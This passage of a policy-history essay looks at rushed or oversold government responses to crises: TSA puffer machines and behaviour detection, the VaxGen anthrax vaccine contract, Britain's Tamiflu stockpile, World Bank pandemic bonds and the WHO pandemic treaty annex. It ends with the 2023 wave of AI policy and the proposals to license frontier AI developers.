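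Officials have also used the powers and systems from that period for many purposes other than counterterrorism. The editors' introduction to *25th Anniversary of 9/11*, a September 2026 essay series on the national security law site Lawfare, says that the expanded powers have largely outlasted the threats that inspired them. In the same series, *Ordinary Origins* (Sharma, 2026) argues that data-sharing systems built for security after the attacks became the infrastructure for today's automated immigration enforcement. Advocates can describe a proposal's first use honestly without knowing how their successors will use it.

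Laperruque (2026), in *Expert Views on Privacy and Civil Liberties 25 Years After September 11*, asked nine experts on privacy and civil liberties how the response to terrorism had changed the United States. They generally agreed that civil rights and liberties had declined, but disagreed about how much. A panel of counter-terrorism officials might well have answered differently.

### The puffer machines

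Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in November 2001 to take charge of airport security, and a year later set up the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed the TSA. In *Homeland Security 25 Years Later*, Johnson (2026), who once led the department, describes it as flawed from the start. The TSA and the department together spent over $795 million on passenger checkpoint technology in fiscal years 2002 to 2008.

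The first new checkpoint technology that TSA sent to airports on its own initiative was the explosives trace portal, commonly called the puffer. It blew bursts of air at a passenger standing inside to dislodge particles from the body and clothing, then analysed them for explosives. The machine took 17 seconds per passenger and could analyse particles as small as a billionth of a gram, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *'Puffer' machines scrapped at airports*. Each one cost about 160,000 dollars. American City & County's *"Puffer" Bomb Screeners Offer Questionable Effectiveness* reports that federal officials presented the puffer as a way to find explosives with unprecedented precision.

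It was meant to fill a real gap, since a metal detector does not find explosives under a shirt. In August 2004 suicide bombers destroyed two Russian airliners, and TSA officials later cited this threat as their reason for moving quickly.

TSA tested the puffers before installing them, and the results were poor. *Aviation Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes the tests. In 2004 TSA ran laboratory tests on early models from General Electric and Smiths Detection. It then tried the General Electric model at five airports and the Smiths model at one. Both companies modified their machines after the first results, and TSA tested them again in the laboratory until May 2005. The machines still did not perform reliably, but TSA began installing the Smiths model in July 2005 and the General Electric model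 in January 2006.

The tests were also less useful than one would expect from their number. TSA had written 157 functional requirements for the puffer but checked only some of them, and officials could not tell the auditors which ones or why. For the field trials, the manufacturers supplied machines configured differently from those that had passed in the laboratory. After officials discovered this, the manufacturers took more than six months to recreate the earlier configuration, and in that time TSA decided to buy from General Electric without a competition. TSA finally installed models that nobody had tried in a working airport. One official told the auditors that TSA had meant to fix the problems after installation, but nobody could explain how.

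Dirt and humidity in airports made the puffers break down. TSA required a machine to run for at least 1,460 hours between critical failures, which is about two months of continuous use. From January to May 2006, the General Electric machines averaged 559 hours, or a little over three weeks. They also needed new filters more often than expected. The field trials had not revealed the problem, partly because TSA collected too little data from them.

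In June 2006, less than a year after the first installation, TSA stopped buying and installing puffers. According to GAO, it had planned to install 434 but had bought 207 and placed 101 of them in 36 airports. More than half the machines ended up in storage. Officials worked with the manufacturers for over a year to improve reliability but failed. A General Electric spokesman nevertheless told AviationPros that the company remained confident in the product's future.

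In a May 2009 post on TSA's blog, Blogger Paul (2009) put the total cost at about 29.6 million dollars, including 6.2 million for maintenance, and counted 94 installed machines. The agency had decided in the summer of 2008 to withdraw them, and 33 were still in use. He also wrote that TSA had just opened a facility for testing equipment in simulated airport conditions before sending it to airports. One of the first readers to comment asked why the agency had bought so many machines without proving their performance.

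GAO criticized TSA for being unable to say whether the puffers detected explosives any better than existing procedures did. It did not establish that the puffers failed to detect explosives. Buying them was premature, and their advocates oversold them by promising precision when the test results should have made them more careful.

On 25 December 2009, two months after GAO published its audit, a passenger tried to blow up a Northwest Airlines flight to Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. In response, TSA more than doubled its planned number of body scanners, from 878 to 1,800, and decided to use them for primary screening where it could. In 2010, GAO reminded Congress of what had happened with the puffers and of its recommendation to test such equipment in working airports before installing it.

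### Behaviour detection

TSA also trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and to refer those who showed enough of them for extra screening. This programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), began in 2003, and TSA started to deploy it more widely in fiscal year 2007. Over about the next six years, TSA spent around 900 million dollars on SPOT, roughly thirty times the cost of the puffers.

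GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) concluded that TSA had introduced SPOT without first validating its scientific basis. It also said that scientists disagreed on whether behaviour detection could be used reliably against terrorism, as Security Magazine reported at the time. The report recommended that an independent panel of experts help validate the programme. The Department of Homeland Security generally accepted the recommendations, and TSA continued to defend the method.

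A validation study published by the department in April 2011 reported that SPOT officers were about nine times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" traveller. But high-risk travellers included people who carried false documents or prohibited items, or whom the police arrested. People who fear arrest may well look nervous at a checkpoint, and finding them does not show that officers would recognise a bomber. GAO also found flaws in the study's methods that limited its usefulness, and noted that referral rates varied enough to raise doubts about how officers applied the indicators.

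GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reviewed four meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier research, covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. In these studies, people who tried to identify deception from behaviour did no better than chance, or only slightly better. Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* quotes a success rate of 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin. It also quotes GAO's summary of a 2008 study for the Defense Department. That study found no compelling evidence that observers could detect signs of fear or nervousness from a distance under operational conditions, and no scientific evidence for using such signs to infer someone's intentions.

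Suppose that one airport passenger in a million is planning an attack and that officers judge each passenger correctly 54 per cent of the time. For every million passengers, they would have a 54 per cent chance of stopping the attacker, but they would also stop about 460,000 innocent people. Officers with a queue to manage can stop only a few hundred of the million, so they would almost certainly miss the attacker.

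Laboratory studies of lying may not apply exactly to a checkpoint, since volunteers have much less to fear than someone carrying a bomb. That is a good reason to run a proper trial before spending hundreds of millions of dollars. GAO recommended that TSA limit future funding for behaviour detection until it had evidence that the indicators worked. The department refused, partly because it disputed the auditors' analysis of the indicators. GAO stood by its findings and referred the question of funding to Congress. TSA continued the programme for several more years, and in 2017 it moved the specialist officers back to ordinary screening.

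SPOT was the most clearly premature of the airport measures, because most of the relevant research was decades old and anyone could have reviewed it in 2003. The officials who bought puffers, by contrast, had to find out for themselves how airport dust would affect the filters.

### Seventy-five million doses of anthrax vaccine

The anthrax letters of 2001 made 22 people ill, five of whom died. The United States already had a licensed vaccine, BioThrax, but it required six doses over 18 months and a booster every year, which made it a poor choice for protecting a city quickly. In the late 1980s, Defense Department researchers had identified an alternative that used a single purified protein from the anthrax bacterium and protected animals with fewer doses. The idea was more than ten years old when the letters arrived. In 2002, the Institute of Medicine supported the development of a new vaccine.

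The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a federal research institute, sensibly began by giving development contracts to two companies, Avecia in Britain and VaxGen, a small American biotechnology firm, so that the project could survive if one of them failed. According to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), VaxGen's first contract, from September 2002, covered basic safety trials and a plan for making up to 25 million doses. The institute had to extend it twice because of problems, including with the vaccine's stability (its ability to stay safe and potent in storage). A second contract, from September 2003, covered three more years of work, including a phase 2 trial to find the right dose.

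Congress passed the Project BioShield Act of 2004 to encourage companies to develop treatments and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Governments are almost the only buyers of such products. The Act let the government promise to buy a product up to eight years before it expected the product to be licensed, but the government would pay only when the company delivered something that met the requirements. The company had a buyer if it succeeded, but it still carried the whole risk that development would fail.

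On 4 November 2004 the health department's preparedness office awarded VaxGen the first BioShield contract, worth 877.5 million dollars, for 75 million doses, enough to protect 25 million people at three doses each. VaxGen had to deliver 25 million doses within two years and, according to The Pink Sheet's *Anthrax Vaccine Is HHS' First Contract Award Under Project BioShield*, the whole order within three. The company was at least a year from completing its phase 2 trial and had not finished the stability tests from an earlier contract. Industry experts told the auditors that the timetable would have been nearly impossible even for a large company.

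The officials responsible were still optimistic, and one put the chances of success at 80 to 90 per cent. This was only his impression, as he had no objective method for judging how mature the product was. A senior person at VaxGen told the auditors that the company had put the chances at 10 to 15 per cent. The preparedness office later used a standard readiness scale to rate the vaccine's state before the award. Industry experts said a vaccine at that level usually needed another five to eight years and had about a 30 per cent chance of succeeding.

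The government, as the buyer, was far more confident than VaxGen, although the garbage can model suggests that a seller will promise too much to a buyer in a hurry. VaxGen's officials knew the odds but signed because they needed the money and hoped that the government would be flexible about dates. Nobody at the company seems to have corrected the government's estimate. One of its representatives told BioWorld that a company of VaxGen's size was in no strong position to argue.

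When the auditors asked why the office had acted so early, officials said they had felt a sense of urgency and wanted to show the public that a better vaccine was on its way. Byman's essay helps explain this urgency. The first of the five mistakes he attributes to American officials and analysts is that they treated 11 September as a sign of even deadlier attacks to come, perhaps with biological or nuclear weapons, when it was exceptional. He makes clear that he is writing with hindsight, and an official in 2004 could reasonably have feared another anthrax attack. But GAO pointed out that three years had passed since the anthrax letters, and officials at the research institute also thought it was too early to buy the vaccine.

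Signing the contract may have slowed the work. The institute cancelled several later stages of its own development contract to free money for earlier stages that VaxGen was struggling to complete, which made the two-year deadline even less realistic. The company never had more than 120 employees, and its chief scientist left at a critical time. Officials also changed their minds about how they would use the vaccine. VaxGen had signed the contract without knowing what data the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would want for emergency use, because the agency did not issue even draft guidance until June 2005, seven months after the award.

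In May 2006 the government gave VaxGen two more years to begin deliveries. In November the FDA blocked the next trial because the company had not shown that the vaccine would remain stable. VaxGen missed its 18 December deadline for starting the trial, and the government cancelled the contract the next day, as reported in CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006).

On the day of the cancellation, Bush signed a law to revive BioShield. Among other changes, it let the government pay companies up to half of a contract's value as they reached milestones. This eased the shortage of cash during development, which had been one of VaxGen's difficulties, but the government could now lose more money if another project failed. Under the original terms, it owed VaxGen nothing for vaccine that never arrived. The government had still lost two years, and some companies had begun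 to doubt that it knew what it wanted. In the meantime, it stocked up on BioThrax, the old vaccine it had been trying to replace.

### A ready law and unready products

The government signed the VaxGen contract three years after the attacks, installed the first puffers after almost four, and began to expand SPOT after five. A policy window in Congress may close within weeks, but an agency with a budget and a mandate to prevent the next attack can keep treating the problem as urgent for much longer. The government should therefore have had time for testing, since the phase 2 trial that VaxGen never finished would have taken about two years.

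In two of the cases, someone in or near the government already knew that the product was not ready. TSA had its own test results for the puffers. The research institute thought the vaccine purchase was premature, and so, in effect, did the company selling it. The officials in charge went ahead even though people had checked, so the garbage can model's explanation, a lack of time to check, does not fit these cases.

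The PATRIOT Act had the opposite weakness. Lawyers had drafted many of its provisions before, and the government could put them into effect at once, without building new systems or waiting for test results. But the Act lacked criticism from people who had not asked for the powers. A weekend spent reading it might have led someone to ask how broadly the phrase "any tangible things" could be interpreted, though it would not have shown whether telephone records help catch terrorists.

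The two kinds of measure also differ in how easily their failures are noticed. A puffer that stops working after three weeks needs repairs that appear in a maintenance budget, so TSA stopped buying puffers within a year. A vaccine that loses its potency fails a stability test. Bulk collection of telephone records achieved very little, but no breakdown revealed this, and secrecy kept outsiders from noticing. Congress ended the practice nine years after the 2006 reinterpretation of section 215. SPOT falls between the two. Officers referred passengers every day and sometimes caught people with false papers, which could look like success, and the program cost far more than the puffers or the failed vaccine contract.

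GAO could audit the purchases because each had a budget, a specification or a body of research to compare it with. Schneier and Cohn complain that, 25 years later, the national security agencies have never produced a full analysis of what mass surveillance costs and what it achieves. The Oversight Board did a partial analysis of the telephone records programme, but only after a contractor had leaked the programme's existence.

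## Pandemic preparedness after bird flu, Ebola and COVID-19

In 2005 the H5N1 strain of bird flu was spreading from Asia towards Europe. It rarely infected people, but it had killed about half of those known to have caught it, and health officials feared that a mutation would let it pass easily from person to person. A vaccine against a new strain would take months to make, so many governments bought Tamiflu, an antiviral drug that Roche already sold for ordinary flu. Regulators advise taking it within 48 hours of the first symptoms.

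### Britain's Tamiflu stockpile

In February 2005 the British health secretary agreed to buy enough antivirals for a quarter of the population. Officials prepared no business case because they thought the situation was too urgent, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). By 2013 the Department of Health had spent £424 million on nearly 40 million units of Tamiflu and another £136 million on Relenza, a similar drug, in case a new virus resisted Tamiflu. By comparison, doctors and hospitals had spent £2.7 million on Tamiflu for seasonal flu since 2002.

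The proposal to stockpile Tamiflu predated the alarm over bird flu. American regulators had licensed the drug in 1999 and European regulators in 2002, and in 2004 the World Health Organization (WHO) had published guidance on using antivirals in a pandemic. Trials had shown that Tamiflu shortened ordinary flu by about a day and could prevent some infections. There was much weaker evidence that it prevented hospital admissions and deaths, which is mainly what governments want from a pandemic stockpile.

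The organisations that had seen the least data were the most confident. The American regulator, the FDA, had individual patient records from every completed trial and did not accept that Tamiflu reduced complications. The European regulator, which had the full trial reports but not the patient records, accepted some evidence on complications but told the auditors it was not particularly extensive. WHO and the Department of Health relied on published literature, and both concluded that the drug reduced hospital admissions. Much of the published evidence on complications came from a 2003 Roche-sponsored analysis of ten trials, eight of which were unpublished.

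In 2008 the department wrote a business case for covering 80 per cent of the population. The Cabinet Office reviewed the evidence and found nothing published to show that antivirals reduced deaths, and very little on complications and admissions. The government's scientific advisory committee on pandemic flu still recommended assuming that antivirals would cut both hospital admissions and deaths by 40 to 50 per cent. For deaths, the committee relied on an unpublished analysis of claims to an American insurer, presented at a conference in Malta in 2005. Urgency can excuse the lack of a business case in 2005, but officials then had three years to ask for the trial reports or commission research.

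### The full trial reports

The Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence, judged Tamiflu effective in 2006. In 2009 a query about unpublished trials started a long public dispute between its reviewers and Roche over access to the data. Roche agreed to release its reports in April 2013, and a year later Tom Jefferson and colleagues published a new Cochrane review, which drew on 20 Tamiflu trials. The drug shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It did not reduce hospital admissions, and it caused more nausea and vomiting. Taken preventively, it roughly halved the number of people who developed symptoms.

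Most of the volunteers were otherwise fairly healthy, and fewer than one adult in fifty was admitted to hospital, whether or not they took the drug. The trials could therefore have missed a worthwhile effect on admissions, and could even more easily have missed one on deaths.

Defenders of the stockpile pointed to a study by Stella Muthuri and colleagues, published a few weeks earlier. It pooled records of more than 29,000 patients admitted to hospital with the 2009 pandemic virus. Those who received Tamiflu or a similar drug had 19 per cent lower odds of dying than untreated patients, and those who received it within two days of falling ill had half the odds. Roche helped fund the study but had no part in the analysis. Critics objected that a patient who dies on the first day in hospital may never receive the drug and so counts as untreated, while anyone treated on the third day has already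 survived for two. This makes a drug look more effective than it is, even if it does nothing.

The two results do not contradict each other, because one concerns mostly mild cases and the other people who were already seriously ill. A large randomised trial in hospitals during the 2009 pandemic could have settled the matter, but nobody ran one. British researchers quickly organised such trials for COVID-19 in 2020. In 2017 WHO moved Tamiflu down to the complementary part of its essential medicines list.

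Buying the drug may still have been sensible. If a pandemic that would kill 200,000 people in Britain had a one in ten chance of arriving before the stock expired, and the government valued preventing a death at £1 million, the expected loss was £20 billion. Tamiflu would then have repaid its £424 million by preventing just over 2 per cent of the deaths. The National Audit Office also thought a stockpile was probably justified, even on cautious estimates of how well the drug worked. But the assumption of 40 to 50 per cent overstated the drug's benefits and helped to justify a larger stockpile than the government later decided to keep.

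The UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* summarises the Public Accounts Committee's criticism in January 2014, including its call for better access to trial data. Channel 4 reported that Richard Bacon, a member of the committee, said the case for the stockpile's current size rested on "judgment rather than on evidence". Patients had used only 2.4 million units of Tamiflu by 2013, mainly in the 2009 pandemic. The Department of Health had written off 10 million, of which 6.5 million, worth £74 million, were still in date. Health services had kept such poor records of how they stored the drug during the pandemic that nobody could be sure it was still good.

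### How pandemic bonds worked

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,300 people, almost all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Foreign governments were slow to send money, and cases multiplied while responders waited. In January 2015 Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, proposed arranging funding before the next outbreak. G7 leaders endorsed the idea that year, and in 2016 the Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility for the world's poorest countries.

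The facility had a "cash window", from which a committee of donors could make grants at its discretion, and a larger "insurance window", which relied on catastrophe bonds and similar contracts called swaps. Insurers had used catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes for decades. An investor lends money for a few years and receives high interest. If a disaster meets the contract's conditions, the investor loses some or all of the loan, and the money pays for the response.

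In June 2017 the World Bank sold 320 million dollars of bonds in two classes (World Bank 2017). Class A covered pandemic flu and coronaviruses and paid investors 6.5 percentage points above a standard interbank interest rate. Class B paid them 11.1 points above the same rate because it was riskier: it paid out at a lower level of severity and also covered Ebola and several other diseases. The Bank arranged another 105 million dollars of cover through the swaps. Donors, mainly Japan and Germany, paid the premiums.

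For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 per cent of the cases.
- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially, by the calculation of an independent modelling firm, AIR Worldwide.

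Class A investors could lose no more than 16.67 per cent of their money to a coronavirus, however bad it was, while Class B investors could lose everything. COVID-19 produced the largest payout that the contracts allowed for such a virus:

| Class | Bonds (million dollars) | Swaps (million dollars) | Share paid out | Payout (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 225 | 50 | 16.67% | 45.84 |
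| B | 95 | 55 | 100% | 150.00 |
| Total | 320 | 105 | | 195.84 |

### Promises and payouts

Kim and his staff promised fast payouts. A post on the World Bank's blog said that money "would flow within days" once an outbreak reached a certain size, spread and speed. Kim went further in a 2017 speech, saying that a lot of money would go out "with the first case" of Ebola. The World Bank's *First-ever insurance and pandemic bonds will save lives and protect economies* (2016) estimated that the facility could have mobilised 100 million dollars by July 2014, three months before money on that scale began to flow.

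At the start of July 2014, when Ebola had killed fewer than 500 people in West Africa, the contracts that the Bank later sold would have paid less than half of what it had suggested. Artemis (2018), a trade publication on catastrophe bonds, reported that an Ebola outbreak with 250 to 750 deaths would cost Class B investors 30 per cent of their money, provided it had spread to a second country. That comes to 45 million dollars, including the swaps.

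The next large Ebola epidemic began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people. Deaths passed 250 by December of that year, but the insurance paid nothing because no second country recorded 20 deaths. A few infected people crossed into Uganda and died there. The contract was better suited to an epidemic like the one in 2014, which spread through three small countries, than to one that stayed mostly inside one very large country. Nobody had presented the cash window as the facility's major innovation, but it provided 61.4 million dollars to fight this epidemic and a smaller one before it.

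China reported the new coronavirus on 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended in late March 2020. AIR first calculated in early April that cases in the borrowing countries were not growing fast enough. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* suggests that this was because those countries included China, which had brought its own outbreak under control. If so, China's success delayed help for countries where the virus was just arriving. In mid-April, AIR published a second calculation showing that the growth condition had been met on 31 March. According to the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)*, 63.34 million dollars from the swaps arrived on 24 April and 132.51 million from the bonds on 15 May. The facility shared the money among 64 countries, an average of about 3 million dollars each.

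A wait of this length can greatly increase the cost of responding to an epidemic. Euan Ritchie and Mark Plant of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, cited WHO estimates that an effective response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later, and $490 million one month after that.

### The case against the bonds

Olga Jonas, an economist who had coordinated the World Bank's work on avian and pandemic flu, was the bonds' most persistent critic. She told Bloomberg in 2019 that they were "a lot of hype" (*Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*, Financial Advisor). Her main argument was that investors accept a given interest rate only if a payout is unlikely enough, so the payout conditions "had to be late" (Alloway 2020, *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*). The 386-page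 prospectus also made it hard for outsiders to see how unlikely a payout was.

Jonas also argued that the Bank did not need the insurance, because it already had billions of dollars for emergencies. People insure their houses because they could not afford to rebuild them. The former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers compared the scheme to insuring his toaster. Ritchie and Plant made the same point by noting that in eight of the previous nine years, the Bank's total disbursements had changed by more than the entire sum insured.

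The facility's defenders could say that it made money, since donors paid 107.2 million dollars in premiums and the poorest countries received 195.84 million. Ritchie and Plant answered that a winning lottery ticket does not show that buying tickets is wise. Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) report in *The devil's in the detail* that Global Health Advocates, a campaign group, had put the yearly cost of premiums and fees at 39 million dollars, against an expected payout of 20 million. Insurance normally costs more than it is expected to return, and the extra cost is worth paying only for protection that the buyer needs.

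Meenan is more sympathetic in *The future of pandemic financing*. He thinks specialists designed the facility meticulously, using the best models available, but it went "a little too far, too quickly" and should have started with something simpler. The facility included the growth test partly because early case counts are unreliable and become steadier with time. Waiting is a reasonable way to find out whether an outbreak has become a pandemic, but it delays money for the people trying to prevent one.

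Haste does not explain these faults, since Swiss Re, one of the two reinsurers that helped design the bonds, said it had worked on them for two and a half years. The garbage can model fits better, because the financial industry already had a product and the Bank had a problem to attach it to. Summers blamed governments that wanted an initiative for the G7 and officials who liked the words "private sector involvement". Even with that much time, the design did not take in useful criticism that was available. Before the facility had faced an outbreak, *Health as a “global public good”* (2017), an article in a medical journal, warned that it might be inefficient and opaque and might overcharge donors. The bonds were a premature way to pay for an early response, and Kim oversold them.

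The World Bank had planned a second version of its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) for 2020 and was adjusting the design in 2019. In July 2020 a spokesperson told the Financial Times that there were "no plans for a PEF 2.0", according to a summary by KFF, an American health policy organisation. The Bank gave no detailed reason, but the slow payments had embarrassed it, and new bonds would have been harder to sell. Investors had bought the first bonds partly because epidemics seemed unrelated to the stock market, and COVID-19 had just made the bonds and the stock market fall together. They would probably have wanted higher interest or an exclusion for COVID-19.

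Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued for improving the facility instead of abandoning it, because asking donors for money after a crisis has begun causes the same delays as before. But the Bank had quicker methods. *The World Bank's Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*, from the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, found that staff could redirect money from existing projects by March 2020, two months before the bonds paid. It described the facility's own funding as "small and not rapid".

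### The American plan of 2021

When Kim announced the bonds in 2017, he said the world was leaving behind "the cycle of panic and neglect". In this cycle, governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it ends, so they are unprepared for the next one. COVID-19 should have given them a very strong reason to break the cycle.

In September 2021 the White House published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on preparing for pandemics. More than a third was for vaccines, and the rest was for treatments, tests, early warning, protective equipment and public health systems. One goal was to have a vaccine against any new human virus tested and reviewed within 100 days, and enough doses for every American within 130 days. Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, compared the effort to the Apollo programme and wanted an initial $15 billion to $20 billion.

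The administration hoped to get this first payment through President Joe Biden's large social spending bill, but the bill failed in the Senate, and the smaller law that replaced it in August 2022 contained no such programme. In March 2022 Biden had asked for even more, 88.2 billion dollars over five years, which Congress also did not provide. That month, House leaders removed 15.6 billion dollars for the current pandemic from a spending bill, although hundreds of Americans were still dying of COVID-19 every day. In December Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness and added a few hundred million dollars to existing budgets for stockpiles and vaccine and drug development.

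During the bird flu alarm, in November 2005, President George W. Bush asked for 7.1 billion dollars to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress provided 6.1 billion within eight months. No pandemic had begun, so the request did not have to compete with spending on a response. By the time Lander published his plan, however, Congress had already spent trillions of dollars on COVID-19, and the two parties disagreed bitterly over the government's response.

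Much of the 2021 plan rested on good evidence. Years of research on related coronaviruses had allowed scientists to design COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and the plan would have paid for similar groundwork on other families of viruses. The deadlines were more speculative, and nobody had shown that all of them were achievable. The proposed funding fell through because of a dispute over a much larger bill, not because Congress had examined the deadlines and found them unrealistic.

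### Vaccines in 100 days

The 100-day target came from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development. In June 2021 the G7 adopted it as the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready for use within 100 days of WHO declaring an international emergency.

Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's sequence was published. Researchers gave a volunteer the first experimental dose of another vaccine on about day 65. But the final large trial and the regulators' review of the vaccine that Britain authorised took 128 days, from 27 July to 2 December 2020. That vaccine would have missed the 100-day target even if every earlier step had taken no time.

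Meeting the target therefore requires doing more of the testing before the outbreak. Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses and test their safety, so that they would only need to adapt one when a new virus appeared. Regulators might then allow limited use based on people's immune responses, before a large trial had shown that the vaccine prevented disease. This is plausible for viruses that resemble well-studied ones, but much less so for unfamiliar ones. A government would also have to decide, on incomplete evidence, how many healthy people to vaccinate, as the Ford administration did in 1976.

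Rwanda's 2024 outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, suggests what preparation can achieve. The country announced cases on 27 September, and within nine days it received doses of an experimental vaccine that researchers had already tested for safety. Health workers received them almost at once, but the outbreak ended before anyone could tell whether the vaccine protected people.

CEPI asked governments and foundations for $3.5 billion to pursue the mission, and they pledged about $1.5 billion at a conference in March 2022. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it would wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that scientists can adapt most quickly to a new virus.

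WHO and the World Bank estimate that poorer countries need an extra $10.5 billion of aid a year to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which the Bank set up in 2022 to pay for preparation rather than emergencies, had raised $1.85 billion by the time Tacheva and colleagues wrote. Applicants to its first round asked for about eight times what was available. Tacheva and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably calculate the return on such spending, and they point out that it competes with money for diseases that kill people every year, so a shortfall against the estimate does not by itself prove neglect.

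### A treaty without its annex

WHO's member states agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The United States had left the talks by then, after President Donald Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO.

The hardest dispute was over what poorer countries would get for sharing samples and genetic sequences of new viruses. Vaccine makers need this material, which often comes from those countries, and the countries want a share of the resulting vaccines. During the bird flu alarm, Indonesia had stopped sharing H5N1 samples because it expected to be unable to afford the vaccines that foreign companies made from them. In 2011 WHO's members agreed a system for flu viruses, which gave negotiators a model. The 2025 agreement extends the principle to other diseases.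 In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

Governments left the details to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", which they meant to adopt in May 2026, but they missed that date too. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), from Geneva and Brasília, urged that the world "finish what it started".

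In September negotiators were still discussing basic questions, including how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, whether to exclude flu viruses, which laboratories and databases should take part, and what countries must do when they detect a pathogen (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Some delegates told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. The same month, one of the agreement's architects warned about the risks of delay (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). In November Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the original negotiations, returned to help lead the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

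Splitting off the annex let governments adopt the agreement while they still remembered the pandemic, but it postponed the part that would decide who gets vaccines. The extra time has allowed careful drafting, but it has also reduced the pressure on richer countries and their manufacturers to make concessions. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments now aim to adopt the annex in May 2027. Countries cannot sign the agreement until then, and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect.

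## The surge of AI policy in 2023

A product launch made governments want AI policy, whereas outbreaks and attacks had created the demand in the earlier cases. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months an estimated 100 million people were using it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of several leading AI companies.

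Between the two letters, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before, and Fortune (2023) reported that several were impressed. In July seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models before release and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of very large models to notify the government and share their test results. Two days later Britain opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks.

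In December European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, adding a chapter on models that people can use for almost anything. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 had no such chapter and regulated AI mainly by its use, such as sorting job applications.

Four proposals from 2023 have a track record through late 2026: licences for developers, thresholds based on computing power, tests for dangerous capabilities, and safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. All four concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

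### Licences for frontier models

When a senator asked Sam Altman what he would do, he proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was less definite, referring to licensing or registration. AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) reported that some experts applauded the idea and others disdained it. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI also called for an international authority to inspect and audit systems above a capability threshold, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

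The idea of requiring approval for AI systems was older than ChatGPT. The lawyer Andrew Tutt had proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2016, and in a January 2022 poll 52 per cent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. But nobody had worked out a licensing scheme for frontier models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a start that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of the 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have needed the licences.

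The paper described a licence for releasing a model widely, similar to the approval a new drug needs, and possibly another for developing it, because a company may use a model internally, or a thief may steal it, before any release. Before training began, a developer might have to show that it had assessed the risks and could protect the model from theft. The paper gave precedents from aviation, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

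Anderljung and colleagues were unusually frank about how little of their proposal was ready. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI activities and said that no existing model appeared to have the dangerous capabilities they had in mind. They left the standards for licence holders largely undefined. They warned that premature action could lock in bad rules, and feared that licences would concentrate power in a few companies. Yet they concluded that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action", so a legislator could have cited the paper to support either acting immediately or waiting.

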